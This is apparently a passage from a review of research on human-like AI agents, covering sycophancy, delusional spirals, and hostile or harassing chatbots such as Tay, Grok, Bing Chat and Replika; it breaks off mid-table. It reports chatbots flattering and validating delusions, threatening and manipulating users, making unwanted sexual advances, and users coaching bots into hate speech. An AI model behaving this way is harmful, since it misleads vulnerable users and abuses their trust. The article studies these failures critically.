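*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) looked for emotional mirroring in more than 30,000 conversations with companions such as Replika and Character.AI. Users had posted them on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, and the researchers tested whether the companion's scores followed the user's.

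The companions seem to have partly matched users' moods, joy more closely than anger. When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the joy score for the companion's next reply was about 0.1 higher on average. The same difference in a user's anger score came with an increase of only about 0.03 in the companion's. Overall, the companions also expressed less anger and disgust than users, and more joy and optimism.

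Chu and colleagues go further and say that companions "amplify" emotions, because replies to an emotional outburst scored higher than the companions' own average. This shows only that companions reacted. To amplify anger, a reply would have to be angrier than the message it answered, and there is no sign of this in the small effects above. The researchers also report that the similarity between messages and replies was far above zero, but they calculated it from scores that are never negative, which made a result above zero almost inevitable. In a more useful test, which compared real conversations with randomly paired ones, the emotions of real partners changed in more similar ways over time.

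Even so, a user and a chatbot can express similar emotions without either copying the other. Two people discussing a funeral, for example, will both use sad words because the subject is sad. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a companion and it screams back in rage. A classifier would probably label both turns angry, but the companion is retaliating, which is nearly the opposite of sharing the user's feelings.

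The screenshots typically show only five turns, and people tend to post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking. The software is also several years old. The closest newer evidence is Kwok and colleagues' finding that models validate and agree with simulated users more than human supporters do with real people.

### Memory and agreement

Jain's team tested whether a chatbot that knows more about a user also agrees with them more. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

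The models answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
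| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving a model the profile without the instruction would help to show whether the instruction caused the difference.

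Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, after conversations about unrelated facts and writing tasks. The Llama results are unreliable, however, because the researchers had to exclude the gibberish it produced with 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations.

They also asked two of the models to explain political topics. Having the history brought the explanations closer to students' views only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. On average, the history did not bring the explanations closer.

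Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for invented people. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. When that conversation came between the matching profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no background.

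So in this test the content of the profile mattered, and extra text alone did not increase agreement. This differs from Jain's results with unrelated conversations, but the teams used different models and tasks. A few of the 14 models could also have moved in the opposite direction from the average. Invented people and messages designed to invite agreement are also a poor guide to how often real users meet the problem.

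The variation among models may be the most important result. Claude 4.6 Opus changed very little and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, which suggests that memory need not make an agent much more sycophantic. Users' manner also mattered. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

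### Long conversations and delusional beliefs

The most serious worry about mirroring concerns delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking, though journalists often call the problem "AI psychosis".

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that users' biases and chatbots' habits reinforce each other. *Folie à deux* is an old name for a delusion that two people share. On this account, a user suggests that he has discovered a new law of physics, the chatbot calls the idea profound, and he returns with more confidence and a bolder version, which the chatbot then responds to.

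Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The simulated user revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires, yet can still become very confident of something false. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not eliminate this risk, nor did warning the user that it might be sycophantic.

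A chatbot can mislead a user without inventing facts. For example, it could give someone who suspects a neighbour of spying ten true reasons for suspicion and none of the innocent explanations. The model shows that even a rational user can be misled in this way, but it cannot show how often this happens to real people.

Case reports show that delusions and heavy chatbot use sometimes occur together. Treuer and Incze cite a report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues about a 26-year-old woman who developed new psychosis after immersive use. She came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* says that many clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks.

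News stories add more cases but tend to cover the worst ones. According to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, researchers found that 71 news articles described only 36 mental health crises in total, so counting articles would make the problem look about twice as large.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom they found through a support group. The chatbot, usually GPT-4o, often rephrased a user's idea, extended it and told the user that it had grand implications. It attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

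The paper gives the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because they include summaries of what the user had said, which good listeners also give. The figure for grand significance is more informative.

About half the logs included discussions of AI sentience. Unlike a suspicion that a neighbour is spying, a belief that the chatbot is sentient is hard for users to check for themselves, so they will probably ask the chatbot and may take its answer as testimony. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) therefore tests models with users whose delusions are about AI itself.

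### Who reinforces whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 such users to estimate how delusional messages affect later ones. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then measured how much each delusional message helped predict later ones, from the same speaker or the other, and how quickly its influence faded.

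They measured influence in log-odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot (mirroring) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

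Mirroring was by far the strongest influence at first, but it faded fastest. After three turns, about 1% of it remained, compared with about 44% of the chatbot's influence on itself. Because this influence lasted longer, it accumulated, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional.

If this is right, a chatbot that stopped echoing its user might still keep repeating itself. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot endorses a delusion and whether it can recover after doing so. The finding also fits the way language models generate text.

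A statistical model that let chatbots influence users fitted the logs much better than one that did not. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but the researchers considered an experiment unethical. A user who asks "What should we do next?" in the middle of a delusional conversation has not endorsed anything, so the chatbot's next delusional reply may seem to originate with the chatbot even though the user was directing the conversation. Labelling errors could have a similar effect, because the language model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional.

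### Newer models and simulated users

Researchers can replay old conversations to test newer models without exposing anyone to harm, as Moore and colleagues did for *DelusionEval*. The original chatbots had produced delusional content in 86.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of that difference has causes other than progress, because GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% in a rerun. The passages had been chosen for bad behaviour, so a second attempt was likely to look better, and the original product may also have used memory or instructions that the test lacked. GPT-5.4 scored well below GPT-4o's rerun, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above it.

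An extra 100 messages of conversation history raised delusional content in GPT-5.4's replies by about 4 points and expressions of a bond with the user by about 6, after controlling for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. A short safety test could therefore miss some problems that appear only after weeks of conversation.

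Other teams test chatbots on simulated users. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit histories and had them talk to GPT-5 and two other models. *SimAI* (2026) created 42 simulated vulnerable users and tested models including Claude Opus 4.5. Such tests are easy to repeat and can show what a chatbot will say to someone who is getting worse, but they are much less useful for showing how the chatbot affects that person. When a language model plays the user, its messages may become more delusional simply because it, too, continues the text in front of it. *SimAI* states that its results describe the models' behaviour and not interactions with real patients.

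### How common the problem is

Population data are scarce. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of Danish patient records. The analysis, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health, for example by reinforcing false beliefs or encouraging self-harm. The true number could be higher, because psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots. The analysis also cannot give a rate for ordinary users, since everyone in the records was already a patient.

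In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. But people with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and the estimate does not show how many of these users became ill, or more ill, because of a chatbot.

In October 2026 a headline went well beyond this evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, reported that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms", and the headline credited "new research". The underlying paper, *Tool or Companion?* by Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), synthesizes earlier work and contains no new data, although the article does mention that the paper draws on existing research.

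Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that developers train models to give replies that people like, users come to trust and seek out the agent that gives them such replies, and these two processes reinforce each other. They write that the risk is that AI amplifies vulnerabilities people already have, rather than directly causing mental illness. This claim is more careful than the headline's and fits the chat logs better. But nobody has yet followed a large group of users from before they became unwell.

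### When users copy the agent

Users pick up language from machines too. In 2011 Holly Branigan and colleagues had people take turns naming pictures with an unseen partner. When the partner used an unusual name for an object, people tended to adopt it. They did this more often when they believed the partner was a computer, and most often when they believed it was a basic one. Presumably they thought a basic computer might not recognize another word.

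Chatbots may now also influence how people speak outside conversations with them. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic YouTube videos began using words common in ChatGPT's writing, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help rather than picking up the words themselves.

It is less clear whether users also catch an agent's emotions. Chu's team checked whether users or agents were first to express each of eight emotions strongly in short excerpts, and users led for seven. Mehta's analysis of much longer conversations found that users and agents influenced each other.

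One user in Moore and Anthis's chat logs deliberately copied the chatbot. The user asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way. Each new conversation began with the chatbot's own mystical language, so mystical replies were unsurprising. The chatbot told the user that they were "emergent behavior".

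Copying a partner's words is usually harmless and often useful. In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs of people repeatedly arranged the same set of abstract figures, with one person describing them to the other. The first descriptions were long and hesitant. Once a pair had settled on a name such as "the ice skater", they could reuse it and needed far fewer words.

An agent can make its replies easier to follow by using the user's vocabulary and keeping its sentences as short as theirs. If a patient asks about a "blood thinner" and the agent replies about "anticoagulants", the patient has to work out whether these are the same drug. The agent can use the patient's term and still correct them if they have the dose wrong.

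## Hostile behaviour by agents and towards them

Hostility can come from an agent, towards a user or a group of people, or from a user towards the agent. An agent that copies its user's vocabulary can also copy insults. Calling a message hostile does not imply that the software feels ill will or that insults hurt it.

Five chatbots became notorious for hostile replies between 2016 and 2025. The hostile language had different sources, and human-like design mattered more in some cases than in others.

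| Agent | Where the hostility came from | Part played by human-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Users who fed it slogans and slurs | Mostly incidental |
| Zo (from 2016) | A crude filter on religious and political words | Shaped its form |
| Lee Luda (2020–21) | Probably real people's private messages, and perhaps coaching by users | Contributed to the cause |
| Bing Chat (2023) | Long conversations, though the exact cause is unclear | Shaped its form and may have contributed |
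| Grok (July 2025) | Other people's posts, combined with old instructions that an update brought back | Part of the cause, on its maker's account |

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a youthful persona, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from users immediately, and a "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a tweet to it. According to Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, organised trolls flooded Tay with racist slogans and slurs, which it repeated. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

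A program with the same two functions as Tay but no persona would have published the same slurs, although users might have enjoyed corrupting it less. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said that some 40 million people in China were using its earlier chatbot XiaoIce and enjoying its stories and conversation. A chatty persona alone evidently does not cause a failure like Tay's, though XiaoIce also had different users.

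Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, had a similar failure nine years later. Late on 7 July 2025 its maker, xAI, updated the software that passes instructions to Grok. The next day Grok praised Hitler and attacked Jews in its replies, and in one it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, and it blamed the behaviour on three lines in them. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two instructed it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response", and to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

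According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The instructions also led it to set aside its "core values" in some cases to give an engaging reply. The instruction to sound human was therefore one of the causes xAI named, alongside instructions to be blunt and to match the tone. xAI said it had found these instructions through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. That is the right kind of test, but the statement gives no separate results for each instruction, so a Grok told only to match each post's tone might have behaved just as badly.

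Matching the tone also cannot explain everything, since Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. PolitiFact notes that two months earlier, Grok had made unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa and had cast doubt on the Holocaust. It attributes the repeated trouble to Grok's training material as well as its instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. xAI had an interest in blaming the prompt, since a company can delete a line of text in seconds but may need months to retrain a model.

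The episode also affected a later version. According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke.

### Lee Luda and Zo

The developer ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. It then made contemptuous remarks about several groups. It answered "disgusting" when asked about lesbians and said that disabled people had to die, according to the reporter Buaeri in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*.

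The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains that ScatterLab had trained Luda's software on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The software then chose each reply from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, rather than composing it as a current language model does. If "disgusting" came from that database, a woman had once typed it, possibly about something unrelated, and it came to express contempt for lesbians when the software selected it as the answer to that question.

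This would also explain why ScatterLab's remedy worked badly. The company filtered out hateful expressions as it discovered them, but a list of forbidden words could not sensibly include "disgusting".

A press report in the AI Incident Database gives another explanation, that groups of users had trained Luda to produce hate speech through a feature that personalised its replies. Both explanations could be true, since the users may have influenced which messages the software picked. Human-like design contributed more here than it did with Tay. ScatterLab made Luda sound like a real young woman by reusing messages that real young women had written in private. With hand-written replies, the character could have kept her name and age without repeating anyone's prejudices.

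ScatterLab suspended the service in January 2021. That April, South Korea's privacy regulator fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for misusing personal information, not for hate speech.

Microsoft had already gone to the opposite extreme with Zo, released a few months after Tay. Zo had the persona of a teenage girl and refused to discuss a long list of subjects, whatever the context. When Quartz's writer told it "I get bullied sometimes", Zo responded sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she said she was bullied for being Muslim, it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah, but not one of church.

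The filter caused the discrimination and would have done so in a program with no personality, but Zo's persona made the refusal a snub. Zo was presented as a friend, and if a user kept raising a forbidden subject it could end the conversation with "like im better than u bye". A message such as "This service cannot discuss religion" would have been just as unfair to Muslim and Jewish users, but less insulting.

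The filter could make Zo turn away a bullied Muslim, but it did not reliably prevent Zo from being hostile. BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers access to a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. In a long conversation with Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) recounts that the chatbot called O'Brien ugly, short and unathletic. The Associated Press report, carried by the Arizona Daily Star, adds that the chatbot threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

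Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* had a different sort of disturbing conversation. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him he did not love his wife. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to love.

Microsoft offered two explanations in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of the user's messages. The second explanation fits these conversations poorly, since neither report describes O'Brien insulting the chatbot's looks or Roose declaring love for it. A looser version may be more accurate, in which a language model continues the kind of exchange it has been given. A reporter pressing a named character to account for its errors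 reads like the start of a quarrel.

Human-like design certainly shaped the result. The threats to O'Brien depended on the chatbot writing as someone with a reputation to defend, which a page of search results does not do. It is less clear whether the persona caused the hostility. Microsoft's fix, announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, did not test this, because it only capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day. A Microsoft vice president told NPR that there had been "a handful" of bad conversations among about a million preview testers, but he gave no count.

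### Harassment by companions

Users of companion chatbots complain more often about sexual advances than about tirades. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika, written between 2017 and 2023, for *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*. They kept the 35,105 short negative reviews, used GPT-3.5 to pick out complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour, and checked its selections by hand. This left 800 complaints, or 2.3% of the short negative reviews.

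That is not the rate at which Replika harassed people. Most users never post a review, the researchers left out long ones, and GPT-3.5 probably missed some complaints. The reviews are more useful for showing what happened:

- In 177 of them, the companion persisted with inappropriate behaviour, often after the user had objected.
- Another 106 described unwanted sexual pictures or requests for the user's own photos.
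- In 93, users complained that the companion began a romantic or sexual exchange and then advertised a paid subscription to continue it.
- In 85, the controls failed. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances and received them anyway.
- Twenty-one reviewers said that they were minors.

The timing of the complaints suggests that decisions by Replika's owner contributed to them. Complaints rose in late 2022, when the company let the companions send "selfies", some of them erotic. They peaked that December at nearly 3% of the month's reviews and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The same change left other users grieving for a partner. The behaviour that some subscribers had paid for was harassment to people who had refused it, so an agent that respected a refusal could have served both groups.

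Human-like design is much more closely tied to the cause here than it was with Tay. A companion chatbot that simulates desire can make an unwanted advance without malicious users teaching it to, while a weather assistant would do so only if it malfunctioned badly.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examined 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit and classed 10,371 of them (29.3%) as containing harmful behaviour by the companion. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful cases, including sexual misconduct (16.3%) and physical aggression (8%).

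These figures are hard to interpret because the category covers companions that role-play a bank robbery or say it is fine to hit one's brother with a belt, as well as those that threaten the user. Some users had given their Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. GPT-4o did most of the labelling and seems to have applied the harmful label more readily than the researchers, who found harmful behaviour in only 22.7% of a random sample of 2,000. People also post conversations because they are unusual, so the posted ones may not be typical.

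### Whether current agents still do this

Newer tests find little open hostility. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable users, including people with depression or an eating disorder, in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. A classifier identified the main emotion in each reply. It was curiosity in 39.8% of replies, caring in 20.7%, and anger, annoyance and disgust in less than 1% each.

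Juneja and Lomidze still judged 15.2% of the replies harmful, and 35.7% when they repeated the test on Character.ai. Most of the harm came from warm support for something dangerous. For example, when a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to help them keep to the plan.

When Replika sympathised with a user, it could also express contempt for a group. One simulated user was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Replika told him that women never stop to consider how their choices affect "guys like you". But Replika sometimes resisted him. It refused something or set a boundary in only 23 of its 1,674 replies, and 18 of those were to him.

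The test provides less evidence about unwanted advances, because the researchers had set every Replika account to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. It therefore doesn't show how Replika treats users who asked for a friend. In scenarios involving risky sexual roleplay, 48.6% of replies were harmful, often because Replika continued a violent scene. In a scenario about sexual consent, 2.1% of replies were harmful.

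*CompanionSafe* (2026), released in October, tests for verbal abuse more directly. In one scenario the agent plays Evelyn, the only person in whom the user has confided. She has been sending nightly messages that call the user a failure, and the user asks her to stop. The agent fails if it keeps sending hostile messages. The test is harder than it looks because staying in character would mean being cruel. A conversation with Gemini 3.8 Flash is given as an example of a safe outcome, but one success is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

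Unprovoked tirades like Bing Chat's therefore seem rare in current companion chatbots, at least with simulated users who are mostly distressed rather than abusive. Only 2.2% of the simulated users' messages to Replika counted as hostile aggression, so the test hardly examined how Replika responds to provocation.

### Users who abuse agents

The chatbot Lee Luda both produced abuse and received it. *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding* (2021) notes that manipulative users had targeted it with sexual harassment. Users had treated voice assistants with female voices similarly for years.

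UNESCO titled a 2019 report "I'd blush if I could", after Siri's reply to a sexual insult. Amazon's Alexa answered a similar insult with "Well, thanks for the feedback". Writers at the companies had chosen these replies, so trolls and training data were not to blame. UNESCO objected that companies gave their assistants female voices by default and then had them deflect abuse or thank the abuser, which might reinforce the idea that women should be obliging and put up with harassment. That objection to the scripts is reasonable, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they changed how anyone treated women.

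Once developers began to train agents on conversations, better scripts alone could not fix how agents responded to abuse. In 2018 Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser compared how different systems responded to sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Some of the trained systems seemed to flirt, and others retaliated. The researchers' own system also responded badly, even though they had removed abuse from its training data.

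*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) covers 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Two automatic detectors between them flagged about 5% of users' messages, but many of these only requested or quoted offensive material. After correcting for such errors in a narrower set of flags, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of messages mistreated the model itself. That estimate includes sexual coercion and attempts to override safety rules, so plain insults and threats were rarer.

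Attempts to override the rules were most common in the first message, as one would expect if people arrived with a prepared trick. Insults, threats and swearing became more common as conversations went on. Among conversations of at least 12 turns, the detector flagged 0.53% of users' messages at the second turn and 1.25% at the twelfth. This looks like growing frustration, but the measure is noisy. In the samples the researchers checked, only 30% of the flagged insults and 12% of the flagged profanity were aimed at the model.

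Some models received 13 times as much harassment as others. Most of that difference appeared in the first message, before the model had replied, so it reflects who chose or tested each model more than how the model behaved. A chatbot that receives an unusual amount of abuse may therefore not be provoking it by its manner.

Apologies were a partial exception. The detector flagged 3.16% of users' messages that followed an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of other messages. Models usually apologise when something has gone wrong, so the failure may have annoyed users more than the apology did. The link weakened but remained after Zeng and colleagues controlled for hostility in the previous message. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked deflected without fixing anything. Yet models that apologised more often received less hostility overall, probably because they were better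 trained in other ways.

These users were testing mostly plain chatbots on a research site. The rates may be quite different for a companion with a face or a bank's chatbot that has just refused a refund.

### Angry customers and human-like bots

In 2022, Cammy Crolic and colleagues reported an analysis of real customer chats at a telecommunications company, along with four experiments. When customers were already angry, a more human-like chatbot left them less satisfied, gave them a lower opinion of the company and made them less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who were not angry did not react this way.

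The explanation they tested is that people expect more of a human-like chatbot, so they are more disappointed when it doesn't help. Suppose an airline has lost a passenger's suitcase. If the chat window introduces "Emma" with a smiling portrait, the passenger may expect the help a capable employee could give, such as ringing the airport. If Emma then offers a link to a form, the passenger would be more disappointed than if an "Automated Baggage Service" had offered the same link. Psychologists call the gap between expectation and performance an expectancy violation. Angry people are more likely to blame someone for it, while a calm customer might just fill in the form.

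If this explanation is right, the name does harm by leading people to expect too much, so a company could keep the name Emma if it made the agent's limits clear at the start. It could also make the agent able to find suitcases.

Ferrario and colleagues likewise note that human-like cues can amplify anger in some contexts. Crolic's results do not show that human-like bots receive more abuse, because they concern dissatisfaction, and a dissatisfied customer may never type an insult.

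### When users comfort the bot

Human-like features can also make people kinder to a bot that has failed. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label 20 pictures with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right about the first 12 and wrong about the other eight, then apologised and blamed working conditions such as long hours, dust and poor cooling.

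The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot. It was either "Jamie", with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It described its troubles either with emotion or as plain facts, and it either used emojis or did not. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to software.

Each feature led people to comfort the chatbot more. The researchers scored people's messages for comfort from 1 to 9, giving 3 or less to those that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings. The typical score, converted back from the logarithms in the paper, was about 4.4 for the chatbot with all three features and 1.7 for the one with none, so even the most human-like version received only mild sympathy. Emotional wording was the only feature that directly made people more willing to help the chatbot with its work, raising the average from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point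 scale.

These results are compatible with Crolic's. Li's participants arrived calm, and the chatbot's mistakes did them little harm, whereas an angry customer has a problem that the bot is failing to solve. The features also appeared at different times. A name and portrait shown at the start can raise hopes, while a story of hardship told after a failure offers an excuse. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a customer can treat an agent kindly but still not return to the company.

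Li's experiment does not show whether apologies help, because every version of the chatbot apologised. It also did not measure abuse, and a person who offers no comfort is not being hostile. A better test would give people a real loss, such as a withheld refund, because someone who has lost a suitcase, for example, might not care about the chatbot's explanation. It would randomly vary both the chatbot's name and its explanation for failing, and researchers could count insults as well as kind words.

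## Whether agreeable agents strengthen hateful or polarised views

An agent does not have to insult anyone to make people more hostile. If it keeps telling a lonely user that the flatmates are selfish, the user may come to despise them, and something similar could happen with a political party or an ethnic group. Critics of human-like design often have an argument like this in mind:

1. Human-like design makes agents warmer.
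2. Warmer agents agree with their users more.
3. Agreement makes users' views more extreme, or makes users more certain of them.
4. People whose views are more extreme or certain are more likely to commit hostile acts.

Each premise is plausible, but effects shrink along a chain like this. Suppose that at each of the four steps, raising the cause by one standard deviation raised the effect by half of one, which would be a lot for this kind of research. Raising human-likeness by one standard deviation would then raise hostile behaviour by only a sixteenth of one. However, agreement could be dangerous even if human-likeness has nothing to do with it, and in that case making agents less human-like would not solve the problem.

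### From human-likeness to agreement

Human-like agents tend to be warm. Relationship-building was the most common human-like behaviour in Ibrahim's benchmark, and the steering vector in Kirk's trials made an agent friendlier as well as more personal. But software that imitates people can also be cruel, as when Bing threatened a reporter and, according to xAI, when Grok praised Hitler. Human-like agents are probably warm mostly because companies prefer to sell pleasant characters.

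There is better evidence that warmth makes chatbots more agreeable. Models trained to be warm affirmed more false beliefs, although later work suggests that much of this effect depends on the training examples. Companion products also seem more agreeable than other chatbots. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ten systems with antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant prompts. Among the nine mainstream systems, the companions (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi) were more likely than the general-purpose assistants to offer emotional or uncritical validation. The companions may also differ from the assistants in their underlying models and safeguards, so warmth may not be the reason.

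Agents can also agree without being especially warm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 ordinary models on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The abstract gives the overall result as "49% more often than humans", which appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps. On general requests for advice, for example, humans endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

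### Whether agreement makes views more extreme

Early research on this question compared chatbots with search engines. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a divisive topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary web search and others used a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same balanced set of articles. On average, the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing opinion exceeded the percentage that went against it by 1.5 points with web search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot. People also typed longer and more opinionated questions to the chatbot, including one that began by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

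The chatbot users' opinions did not become more extreme, and their essays were no more one-sided than the web searchers' essays. However, when they then read one new article from each side, they showed a stronger preference than the web searchers did for the one they agreed with.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot opinions. When its opinion matched the participant's, the bias in queries rose to 43 points. Participants' attitudes also moved 0.27 points on a six-point scale further in the direction they already leaned, compared with no movement for a neutral chatbot. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The evidence is weaker still because the neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned participants between the two groups. A chatbot that opposed participants' opinions did little to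 balance their searches.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested agreement more directly in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that 1,083 Americans took part in the first, and most of them briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate or challenge the participant's view, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

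*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. These shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation. The experiments cannot show whether the effects would accumulate over many conversations or wear off.

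Cheng's team studied quarrels rather than politics. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an agent that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

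| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" with a sycophantic agent | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
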